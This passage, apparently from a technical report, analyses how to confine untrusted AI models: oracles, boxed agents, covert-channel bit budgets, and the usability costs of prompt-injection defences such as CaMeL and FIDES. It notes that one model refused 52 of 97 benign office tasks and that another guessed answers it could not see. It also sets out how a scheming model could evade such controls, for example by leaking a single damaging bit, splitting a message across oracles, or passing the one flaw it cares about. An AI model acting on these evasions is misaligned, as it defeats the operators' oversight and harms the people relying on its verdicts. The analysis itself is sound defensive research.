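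Heitzig prefers to let the answer take its own effects into account. The difficulty is that several answers may then be correct. If a start-up's investors read the forecast, predicting a 10% chance of success might make 10% accurate, and predicting 90% might make 90% accurate. An oracle that picks between them is deciding the company's future. Heitzig would have it report a set of probabilities by a fixed rule, namely the smallest set C for which

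C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where f(C′) is the probability of success if the oracle announced C′. This removes the oracle's choice between self-fulfilling answers, though people still have to trust its estimates of how they would react.

A more serious objection is that an untrusted model might not be trying to maximise this reward. Wei Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that training may produce a model with some other aim that happened to score well. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that ordinary training penalises such behaviour if it appears in the training episodes. The random draw helps because the model can't tell in advance which answers will count as training. But if only 1% of answers are hidden, a schemer that waits for the right question has a 99% chance that people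 will read its harmful answer.

The scoring system also has to be secure. Wei Dai first argued that simply comparing two stored numbers left no room for cheating, but later had doubts. A model might try to reduce its error by changing the true value instead of improving its prediction, though it would have to escape its confinement to do so.

In later designs, the world where nobody reads the answer is hypothetical. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model, so the operators don't have to discard any real answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a predictor what would happen if a random number had led everyone to ignore its output. It warns that the hypothetical world must contain no other powerful AI, since the predictor might reproduce what that AI would write. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI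 Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that has no memory and learns only from a fixed dataset, so the effects of its answers never enter its training.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list that the operators have judged safe. In the simplest version it can say only yes or no. People read every answer, act on it, and then reward the oracle according to what happened. If the list contains |L| companies and the question is which share price will rise most, the reward could be

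R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where r(o) is the chosen company's final rank. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

The design assumes that no answer on the list could lead to the oracle's release, and that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. If it pursued anything beyond that reward, it could give a series of answers that are each safe but add up to a dangerous message.

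The oracle earns its reward after people have read its answer, so it may have an incentive to pick an answer that makes itself true. For example, recommending a share can push up its price. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) finds that when a forecast affects the outcome, the report with the best expected score almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen after making it. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose asking only questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it.

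Splitting a question among several oracles can also undermine a limit on message length. Suppose the operators believe any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half on its own, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore check and reward each answer before asking for the next.

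By this standard the code checker isn't a low-bandwidth oracle, even though its list has only 16 entries. Its operators can judge each verdict safe, but they release 10,000 verdicts together, and nobody can review every possible combination. Following the design would require them to confirm each verdict before requesting another, which would mean examining every file themselves.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a software version of the short list, a boundary that accepts only certain types of message from an AI agent. The boundary limits leaks in the same way as the code checker's fixed list of verdicts. The paper relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. So no later processing can make a verdict reveal more about the files than it did when the guard released it.

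### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that receives feedback only inside a sealed room. A human operator sits with the computer, gives it a task and rewards its answers. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent receives zero reward for any remaining steps. The agent has no reason to seek power outside, because it maximises only the current episode's reward and can't affect the outside world until that episode is over. Unlike the code checker, the agent remembers earlier episodes.

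The agent also has to believe this. It learns how the world works from experience, and it could come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, that belief fits the agent's experience as well as the true one does. The agent might then try to persuade the operator to go out and arrange for someone to change the number.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ units of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. They assume that an accurate theory in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than one that models only the room. Under this assumption, they prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles on a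 harmless theory approaches one. Their evidence for the assumption is only loosely related to it. They found that among high-scoring AI agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory.

The most persistent objection is that the agent learns to give answers that look good to the operator. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an earlier version of the work, Wei Dai imagined asking the agent whether certain symptoms require emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, the agent has a reason to say no, because the operator would otherwise leave and end its rewards. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, but argue that such deception isn't dangerous and that people can fix it by trial and error, for example by using the next episode to ask for the best argument against the previous answer. Their argument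 depends on people discovering the mistake before acting on it does serious damage.

Christiano also objected that the proof describes only what happens in the limit, after an unknown number of episodes, and Cohen offered only informal arguments about the period before that. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe the algorithm as "not remotely tractable", because it has to consider a vast number of theories of the entire world. The proof also assumes an agent built to maximise a known reward, and putting a language model with unverified aims in the same room would not give it that agent's motives.

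### Readers who come to rely on the answers

Even an AI that can only give advice may gain influence as people get used to following it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with a number, ε, for the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice:

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(1 − ε_t).

Oberman assumes that the AI earns approval for each answer and that people who rely on it approve more readily. Its messages can build this reliance, which fades over time. The AI can then earn more approval overall by giving slightly less useful answers that build reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough to make up for the approval it loses at first. In one worked example, this strategy doesn't increase total approval in sessions of up to 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. A safety check at deployment can't distinguish the two cases,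 because it measures reliance before the advice has had time to change it.

Short sessions work in this model because each reset returns the person's reliance to its starting level. Clearing the code checker's memory wouldn't reset the engineers' reliance, because they would remember that its last thousand verdicts had been right. If the checker's weights are frozen, it gains nothing from the engineers' approval during use, but training on people's ratings might already have taught it to seek approval.

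Oberman's other safeguard is to cap the AI's influence at a level that its answers can't raise. The operators could require engineers to judge a fixed share of files without seeing the AI's verdicts, however good its record became. This would limit how much the engineers could depend on the AI, but it wouldn't fix flawed products that had already shipped.

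## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

Making engineers judge some files without the model's verdicts takes up their time. Most other restrictions have drawbacks too, such as slowing the system down or stopping the model from finishing tasks it could otherwise do. Operators who ignore these drawbacks may end up with a system too restricted to be useful, which Moskowitz and Kang call a "secure brick", or with staff who undo the restrictions to get their work done.

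### Noise and delay in a shared database

Defenders can lower a covert channel's capacity by adding noise or by slowing each message. Moskowitz and Kang use a database to show that adding noise can also slow honest users.

The database keeps copies of Low's data at several levels more secret than Low's. When Low wants to change an item, everyone involved votes, and the change goes ahead only if nobody objects. A trusted program counts the votes and tells Low only the result. A Trojan horse controlled by High, a user at one of the more secret levels, can still send Low a message by rejecting a change to send a 1 and approving it to send a 0.

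A 1 always arrives correctly, because one vote against is enough to block the change. A 0 arrives correctly only if the n other users also vote in favour. If each of them votes against with probability p, the chance of that is a = (1 − p)ⁿ. The standard formula for a channel of this shape gives a capacity of

C = log₂[1 + a(1 − a)^((1 − a)/a)] bits per tick,

where each vote takes one tick of the clock. If there is no Trojan horse, all n + 2 users, including Low and High, vote against with probability p. The average wait for an honest change is then

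E = 1 / (1 − p)ⁿ⁺² ticks.

The table gives the results for 13 other users. The last column multiplies capacity by the average wait.

| Chance of each user voting against | Capacity (bits per tick) | Average wait (ticks) | Bits that could leak during that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 4.9 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 28.4 | 0.84 |

At p = 0.1, the noise cuts the capacity by 85% but makes honest users wait almost five times as long. If the operators need a fixed number of changes, the system must run longer, which gives the Trojan horse time to leak most of the information the noise would otherwise have blocked. Noise is more useful when the secret matters only for a short time.

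Not every restriction is this expensive. IOValve's hardware, for example, slowed the fine-tuning of language models by only 2% to 4%.

### Working without memory

Clearing memory between calls barely reduces the code checker's usefulness, because its verdict on one file rarely depends on its verdicts on earlier files. The loss is greater when each attempt at a task builds on the last. A model repairing an unfamiliar program must work out again in each call how the program fits together, and it may repeat a repair that has already failed.

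Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, give indirect evidence of how much usefulness the restrictions remove. They tested agents that operate ordinary desktop software, giving them several attempts at each task but no information about earlier failures. On one set of 60 tasks, the success rate rose from 42% on the first attempt to 65% within five attempts. If every task had a 42% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 93% of them.

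The shortfall suggests that some tasks were hard for the agent every time. Some models also wrote very similar plans on each attempt, so trying again rarely helped. A note about what had gone wrong might have prevented some of these repeats, but the experiment didn't test agents with such notes.

In these figures, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeded, so in practice somebody would have to recognise which attempt had succeeded. Repeated attempts are therefore a better substitute for memory when a trusted program can check the answers.

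### Working without test results

Coding agents run programs to check whether their changes work. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and found that running code had limited benefits. Agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task across the combinations of agent and model it studied.

*ExecCritic* (2026) measured how much test results helped GPT-5.6 repair software. The table shows the share of faults the model repaired in two versions of SWE-bench.

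| Benchmark | No test feedback | Feedback from tests a model wrote | Feedback from privileged tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |

The privileged tests, which a model wouldn't normally have, fail on the faulty code and pass once it is correctly repaired. On the harder benchmark, Pro, withholding the results of model-written tests would lower the score by less than one percentage point, while withholding those of the privileged tests would lower it by almost 12. The loss from removing feedback therefore depends on how good the feedback would have been. *ExecCritic* also found that feedback from model-written tests can make repairs worse.

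Operators can keep some of this benefit without giving the model full error messages. A trusted program could run the tests on a private copy of the code and return only "pass" or "fail". At 8.8 runs per task, the model would receive fewer than 9 bits. If the tests involve only code the model has already read, it learns nothing new about the outside world from the results. The model could still adjust sabotaged code until it passed, so operators should hold back some tests for a final check.

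### The dual-model pattern, CaMeL and FIDES

Defences against prompt injection provide more evidence about hidden results and restricted answers. Prompt injection means hiding hostile instructions in data that a model will read, such as an email telling an AI assistant to forward the user's private files. Developers of these defences generally assume that the model itself is honest, so their tests don't show whether the defences would contain a scheming model. But the tests do show how much useful work a model can do under similar restrictions.

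Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, but it never reads outside data. A quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes requests between them and replaces the data with labels.

To summarise an email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it and store it under a label such as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1, which the controller stores as VAR2, and instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model never sees the text stored under either label. Willison makes one exception and lets the privileged model see a category chosen from a fixed list, because software can check that the category is on the list.

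CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, has the privileged model write a complete program before any outside data arrives. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can block forbidden actions, such as sending private data to the wrong person. Hostile data can't add new branches to the program, but it can affect which planned branch the program follows and what it sends. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of hostile text in a calendar altering an email that was already part of the plan.

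*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the privileged model choose one step at a time. FIDES labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, much as the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules do, and hides results from the model that are less trustworthy than the data already in its context. The model can then query the quarantined model for a limited answer, such as yes or no. FIDES ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry, so its rules can accept a yes-or-no answer where they would reject free text.

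### What hiding results costs

Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the right actions depend on the data. For example, an agent can send somebody the user's last three emails without reading them, but it can't schedule a meeting "if one of the emails asks for one" without learning what they say.

The researchers tested OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office tasks. The table gives its success rates without attacks.

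| Type of task | No defence | Untrusted results hidden | FIDES without enforced rules | FIDES with enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 70.0% | 24.5% | 77.5% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 2.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 28.8% | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| Slack messages | 87.6% | 17.2% | 79.0% | 54.3% |

Hiding untrusted results almost eliminated success on the travel tasks, because they all required some model to read the data. FIDES recovered much of the loss, but without enforced rules the privileged model could also read the hidden text. In that set-up, 21 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, an older model, and none did once FIDES enforced its rules. The last column is therefore the fairest measure of how much usefulness the defence takes away. The loss was largest in banking, partly because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the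 instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

With results hidden, GPT-4o scored higher than o1, from 38% to 57%, but it guessed some of the correct answers. One task asked for the price of a New Year's gift. The agent couldn't see the payment descriptions, so it chose the only payment dated 1 January, which happened to be right. A model that lacks information may therefore give a confident answer instead of reporting that it can't do the task.

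Newer models work better with CaMeL, though not in every case. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent assigns work to several others, using 112 industrial maintenance tasks and a version of AgentDojo adapted for multiple agents. Each agent ran CaMeL separately, with no rules about where data could go, so the table shows only the usefulness lost by planning without seeing results.

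| Model | Maintenance, no defence | Maintenance, CaMeL | Office tasks, no defence | Office tasks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 office tasks even though they contained no attack, so its office figures cover only the other 45.

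Most of the failures happened because a result revealed the need for a step that the program didn't include. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar one. The program didn't check for this and continued with the wrong data.

Operating a computer is harder still, because the next click depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues had CaMeL's privileged model plan for every pop-up and error it could anticipate. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of large commercial models when allowed five attempts at each task. On the first attempt at the same 109 tasks, it succeeded 28% of the time.

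CaMeL also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

All of these experiments could use a capable model as the planner. Operators who don't trust their best model would have to quarantine it and let a trusted model, probably a weaker one, make the plans. Foerster and colleagues found that the planner affected success more than the model that read the screen. With five attempts per task, the success rates of three very different screen-reading models were within 3.3 percentage points of each other. With a weak planner, the restrictions could therefore reduce usefulness much more than the tables show.

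### Answers limited to a fixed type

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the privileged model see the quarantined model's answers only as numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. They tested three agents with and without this limit.

| Task | Model | Success without the limit | Success with the limit | Successful attacks without the limit |
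|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

No attack succeeded with the limit in place. The shopping agent lost no usefulness because a customer review reduces easily to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. Likewise, the scheduling agent mainly needed a list of times when the other person was free.

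Bug reports are harder to compress. The quarantined model read the report and returned the bug type, the likely difficulty of the repair and a list of suspicious code regions. A second model used these to write three repair plans, and a judge that had seen the report picked one by number. Jacob and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to losing the report's natural-language detail.

This experiment gives some idea of what the code checker's operators would gain by asking for more than a verdict. Jacob and colleagues' scheme has 52 types of bug, three levels of difficulty and eight possible roles for a code region. With 10,000 files of up to 1,024 lines each, a report naming three regions would carry about 120 bits, including the choice of plan. A 500-token explanation could carry 500 bits at the planning rate of one bit per token. The report would therefore leak about a quarter as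 much as the explanation. If the experiment's results carried over, another model could still repair about two-thirds as many bugs with the report as with the explanation.

Operators can't copy Jacob and colleagues' permitted types unchanged, however. They allow whole numbers because a number can't give the privileged model an instruction, but a large enough number can contain an entire encryption key, so every number from an untrusted model needs a fixed range. For example, two whole-number scores from 0 to 10 together carry just under 7 bits.

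### Which work tolerates the limits

The table ranks kinds of work from the least affected to the most affected, assuming that the operators apply all three restrictions.

| Kind of work | Likely cost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying and scoring | Very low | Each item stands alone and the answer is short |
| Proofs that a program can check | Low | A trusted checker can confirm the result |
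| Filling in fixed fields, such as meeting times | Low | The operators know in advance what they need |
| Office tasks with predictable steps | Moderate | The model can plan most steps beforehand |
| Debugging | High | Repairs depend on test results and detailed descriptions |
| Operating a computer | High | Each step depends on what the last one did |
| Research and other long projects | Very high | The work needs memory, new information and open-ended answers |

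The positions of proofs and research are based on reasoning, not experiments. A proof checker's response depends only on the proof it receives, so a model can see that response without learning anything about the outside world. The proof can also stay inside the sealed network if the operators only need to know whether a statement is true. Releasing "proved" or "not proved" takes one bit, though a mathematician who wants to understand the proof will need much more.

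Research suffers because the questions change as results arrive, and the most valuable answer may be one that nobody thought to list. Each restriction can also make the others more harmful. For example, a debugging model could learn from failure through either test results or notes on which repairs people had rejected, but removing both takes away both ways to learn.

Dividing up a project can reduce how much usefulness is lost to the restrictions. For example, an untrusted model could rank 1,000 research papers by relevance, and people or a trusted model could then read the top 20 and decide what to investigate next.

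### How convenience reopens channels

People usually reopen a channel to regain a function they lost by closing it. Moskowitz and Kang describe a payroll program that asks High to calculate an employee's pay from hours stored at Low, then resets the hours to zero. The program would normally wait for High to finish, which creates the same timing channel as any other acknowledgement. The secure version replies to Low immediately and keeps old copies of the hours for High to read.

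Removing the acknowledgement closes the channel, but the system may then delete an old copy before High has read it, and Low never finds out if a request is lost. Staff who have to correct the resulting payslip errors have a good reason to ask for the acknowledgement back.

Similarly, automatic retries can leak secret data. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss this criticism of CaMeL's original software, which tries again when a program fails. Whether a rule blocks an action can depend on secret data, so a series of failures can reveal some of it. Their own version doesn't retry, which avoids this leak but gives up the chance to recover from an ordinary mistake.

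Even if each agent keeps outside data separate from its instructions, the two can mix when one agent delegates to another. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments, an agent summarised a database of job applicants and put the summary into its instructions to a second agent, which was supposed to post it on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction, which the second agent treated as part of its orders, so it also emailed the data to an outsider. Passing outside data separately from instructions stopped every such attack in their office tests, but it lowered success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

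Asking people to approve each exception doesn't solve the problem if there are too many requests. Willison predicts that users will learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and points out that an assistant needing constant approval no longer saves much work. Even a safety measure can open a channel, as OpenAI found with the package repository it had set up partly to keep agents away from public software sites.

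Operators can often meet these needs with a narrower return channel. The payroll system could send one acknowledgement at a fixed time each night, and a debugging model could receive a pass or fail instead of the full error log. Operators should still add each of these channels to the inventory of paths and limit how often anyone can use it.

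## Judging whether a limit on information is a limit on harm

Operators set a bit budget to prevent damage, but the budget itself limits only how much information gets out. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on information may not limit harm when the sender chooses what to leak. A model that can send only a few bits may still be able to send the most harmful ones.

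### The strategic confinement argument

The note, written in June 2026, modifies Lampson's billing example. Suppose the service calculates the bill with complicated proprietary software that the customer can't run or inspect, so the customer can tell only whether the amount looks roughly right. The customer then loses their best defence, which is to work out the bill independently, as Lampson advised. The only remaining guarantee is that the total leak can't exceed the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills. The operators of the code checker are in a similar position, because they can check the format of 10,000 verdicts but can't work out the verdicts themselves.

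Schroeder de Witt then supposes that the service and its owner can both reason about what the other knows and wants. The argument has four premises:

1. Some output has to remain if the system is to be useful, so the capacity never reaches zero.
2. A strategic sender chooses what to leak by how much damage it would do.
3. Some very damaging facts are short. Whether a person is likely to default on a loan is a yes-or-no matter, however long the bank's file on that person is.
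4. The sender and the receiver have enough knowledge in common to settle on the same fact without discussing it. The message therefore has to carry only the answer, because both sides already know the question.

If all four premises hold, one bit can be enough to cause the worst outcome, and cutting a channel from 1,000 bits to 10 may not improve the worst case. Lampson could ignore this problem because an ordinary billing program has no goal that would make it leak a customer's credit score rather than a random fragment of the file.

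Schroeder de Witt partly agrees that this resembles data compression, with the shared knowledge serving as a codebook. The limit on bits still holds, because information theory already allows for any code the two sides might use. The concern is that the sender chooses which information survives the compression based on the damage it can do.

The note supports the fourth premise with other researchers' studies of how models coordinate without communicating, and contains no experiments of its own. It also cites preliminary evidence that agents agree on compatible schemes more reliably when they have shared documents, repeated contact and common knowledge. Clearing memory between calls removes some of these aids, but the model and an outside copy would still share everything they learned in training.

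### When a leakage limit does limit harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the sender and receiver can't settle on the same harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

The first condition does not help the operators of an untrusted model, because they already treat the model as if it might work against them.

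The second condition matters mainly when the bit budget is very small. Suppose the verdicts might reveal any of 1,000 facts, and the receiver doesn't know which one to expect. Naming the fact takes about 10 bits, and stating whether it is true takes one more. A sender limited to one bit couldn't do this, but 11 bits is a tiny fraction of a 40,000-bit budget. The operators of the code checker therefore gain little by keeping outsiders ignorant of what the model has read, unless the outsiders also don't know how to decode the verdicts.

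The third condition is hard to meet because the most damaging facts often have very little entropy. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has 1 bit of entropy. If only one release in 1,000 has a serious flaw, whether the next release has it has just 0.011 bits of entropy, and any channel that carries useful verdicts must have a higher capacity than that.

Keeping a channel's capacity below a short fact's entropy doesn't make the fact safe, either. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be true or false, so its entropy is one bit, and noise flips the message 11% of the time. The channel's capacity is then half a bit, but the receiver will be right 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Schroeder de Witt says elsewhere in the note that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact. That is the safer reading of the condition, and operators should apply it to all runs together,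 because a receiver can combine several unreliable signals into a reliable one.

The argument also weakens an older proposal for a safe oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested that designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. If a dangerous message can be one bit long, no length is safe. Their other approach, a list of answers that people have judged safe, holds up better because it depends on what the answers would lead to. But whoever draws up the list would have to consider how an accomplice might read each answer, as well as how an engineer would.

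### Short messages and gain functions

Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion addresses part of this problem. They showed that a channel with no long-run capacity can still leak a short secret, and they called for limits on a message's length, timing and accuracy. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, the accuracy limit would have to be only slightly above 50%, because a receiver with no information guesses right half the time.

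Defenders also have to decide which short messages need protection. Moskowitz and Kang wanted the limits to tighten as the data became more sensitive, which works only if defenders know what is sensitive. A strategic model that has read 10,000 source files might find a damaging fact that its operators have never thought about.

Gain functions come closer to Schroeder de Witt's argument because they measure a leak by its value to an adversary. Schroeder de Witt accepts this but points out that the analyst normally supplies the gain function, whereas here the sender and receiver choose the goal.

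This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the limit of log₂ M bits for a system with M possible outputs holds for every non-negative gain function. This follows from a result that Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues call the Miracle Theorem in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014). The limit therefore covers a sender who picks the most damaging fact, including one the analyst overlooked.

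It also covers facts that aren't in the files. For example, an outsider might know that the company uses a certain software library for only one client, so a leak about the code is also a leak about the client. Alvim and colleagues prove that the channel's capacity limits this indirect leakage, however much the outsider knows about the connection.

But the theorem limits only how many times larger an adversary's expected gain can become. Alvim and colleagues use an example to show how misleading this can be. A database holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users, and a program reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. For an adversary who wants the whole database, the chance of guessing it goes from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. An adversary who would be satisfied with any one password goes from a 1 in 1,024 chance to certainty. The leakage is 10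 bits in both cases, because the chance grows by a factor of 1,024.

Operators therefore need to know how close an adversary already is to having the information it needs. A 256-bit key is still infeasible to guess after a leak of 40 bits, but a single bit can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. Alvim and colleagues propose measuring the difference between the adversary's expected gain before and after the leak, which can be expressed in money.

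So most of the mathematics behind strategic confinement was available before 2026. Schroeder de Witt describes the work as a reinterpretation of confinement, which seems fair. Its contribution is to spell out what must be shown before a limit on bits can be treated as a limit on harm, and to explain why skipping that step matters more when the sender is a capable model.

### What the receiver can do

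A leaked fact does no damage until somebody acts on it. Suppose an attack on the company's next software release would cost $100,000 and would bring in $1 million only if the release contains a particular flaw. There is a 5% chance that it does. An attacker with no other information would lose $50,000 on average, so they would have no reason to try.

If the code checker can send one bit that reveals whether the flaw is there, the attacker pays for an attack only when it will succeed, and gains an average of $45,000 per release. The Miracle Theorem doesn't apply here because a failed attack has a negative gain. If it did apply, the bit could at most double the attacker's expected gain, which was $0 before the signal.

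The operators can make this signal worthless without removing any bits. If they repair the flaw before the release, or make the attack cost more than $1 million, the attacker gains nothing from knowing about the flaw. They can also keep the verdicts inside the organisation until engineers have repaired it, so that any signal reaches the attacker too late.

An experiment in *text compression can help secure model weights* shows how much the value of a bit depends on who receives it. Anthropic's Haiku model asked the stronger Opus model ten yes-or-no questions. In 37% of the cases where Haiku corrected a wrong answer, Opus confirmed most of Haiku's reasoning and exposed one or two misconceptions. The answers didn't help when Haiku's questions missed its actual mistake. A receiver on the far side of a one-way channel can't choose what to ask, as Haiku could, so the experiment probably overstates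 what a few covert bits would achieve.

Listing every receiver can be as hard as listing every path. If the company publishes its repairs, outsiders can see which files the engineers changed and infer some of the verdicts. A receiver could also be another program, such as a copy of the model running elsewhere with internet access. Limiting what receivers can do works best when the operators control the thing under attack, as they do with their own software. It works poorly for facts about a third party, such as a medical diagnosis, because almost anyone who learns the diagnosis could use it to do harm.

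Schroeder de Witt also concludes that designers should make sure undetected messages can't cause unacceptable harm, but gives few details of how. Schroeder de Witt suggests changing agents' incentives and what they know in common, but admits that nobody has clear tools for the second.

The note also predicts that more capable models will help attackers more than defenders. Better models help overseers monitor, probe and narrow channels, but it is unclear how much those measures limit harm, and the agents also get better at coordinating and hiding messages. This argument leaves out that a better model could also help engineers find and repair flaws before an attacker learns of them, which would make any signal less useful.

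### Harm that needs a large secret

The older reasoning still works when the harm depends on a large amount of information. Nobody can run a stolen model from a one-bit summary of its weights. Schroeder de Witt agrees that ordinary capacity limits often satisfy the third condition when harm is spread over many bits. Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it limits outgoing data, using the size of the weights as a security advantage.

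The operators still have to calculate the smallest useful version of the secret. Brown and colleagues showed that thieves can compress weights heavily. If an organisation runs a publicly available model with a small private add-on, only the add-on is secret. *Text compression can help secure model weights* puts the size of such an add-on at 10 to 200 megabytes. At 40,000 bits per run, the code checker could send 10 megabytes in 2,000 runs. At one run per hour, that would take 83 days, compared with 23,000 years for a terabyte of weights.

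### Harm through the intended output

An untrusted model can also do serious damage without leaking anything. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 source files contain a flaw, and the code checker returns "no flaw found" for every file. Since the output is always the same, it carries no information about the files. The guard would accept it and no search would find a hidden message, but 500 flawed files would pass the check.

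Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, explain why limits on leakage don't cover this. They distinguish two kinds of damage to a program's output. Contamination is untrusted information that gets into an output people trust. It mirrors leakage, in the way that Biba's rules mirror those of Bell and LaPadula, and analysts can measure it with the same mathematics. Suppression is the loss of information that the correct output would have contained. If T_spec is the correct output and T_impl is what the program actually returns, the suppression is

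PS = H(T_spec | T_impl),

the uncertainty about the right answer that remains after somebody has seen the program's answer.

A secrecy analysis measures what an output reveals, so it doesn't treat suppression (leaving something out) as a failure. A proof that a channel leaks less than a certain number of bits therefore can't show that the channel's verdicts are right.

The code checker illustrates the difference. If each file independently has a 5% chance of being flawed, the correct answers about which files are flawed contain about 2,860 bits in total. A checker that always returns "no flaw found" suppresses all of them, but the operators would easily notice, because they expect it to flag about 500 files. A schemer would do better to report 499 flaws correctly and pass the one that mattered most to it. That would suppress at most about 13 bits, or 0.5% of the total, but the product would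 ship with a serious flaw.

Measuring suppression therefore has the same problem as measuring leakage, because an average over many bits reveals little about how much any one of them matters. The measure also assumes that the reader knows how the program behaves. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program that returns the right answer with its bits in reverse order suppresses nothing, because a reader who knows about the reversal can undo it. A checker that swapped "flawed" and "not flawed" would likewise get a perfect score, but engineers who believed its verdicts would repair the wrong files.

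Tightening the bit budget can make integrity worse. Clarkson and Schneider prove that when a program releases part of a secret and withholds the rest, the leakage and the suppression of its input always add up to the information in the secret. Most of what the code checker withholds is detail that nobody asked for. But honest verdicts from the full list of 16 contain about 4,800 bits per run, so a budget below that would force even an honest model to leave something out. A 256-bit key is far smaller, so as long as the operators want all 10,000 verdicts, any budget large enough for the honest ones is also large enough for the key.

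Redundancy can reduce suppression. Clarkson and Schneider analyse a code that sends each message three times and has the receiver take the majority. If each copy arrives correctly with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 0.9, this is 97.2%. Three reviewers who are each right 90% of the time would do equally well by majority vote if their mistakes were independent. The mistakes of three copies of an untrusted model with the same hidden policy would not be independent, because all three would pass the same file.

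### A procedure for assessing a deployment

Operators can use these distinctions to check whether the restrictions on a particular system protect against the harms they care about.

1. **Name the harms.** Describe each one as an event, such as "an outsider decrypts our customer records". Include harms that the intended output could cause by being wrong.
2. **Work out how many bits each harm needs.** Use the smallest useful version of the secret, and assume that the receiver already knows what the message is about.
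3. **Identify who would have to act.** Write down what that person or program would need, such as money, access to a system or trust in the verdict.
4. **Compare the need with the measured budget.** Add up every path and every call that can read the secret, for as long as the secret stays valuable.
5. **Test the paths.** Replace the model with a test program that tries to send random data to a cooperating program outside. An untrusted model might hold back during a test, so its failure to send anything would prove little.
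6. **State what covers the rest.** Name a safeguard for each harm that the budget doesn't prevent, and put someone in charge of it.

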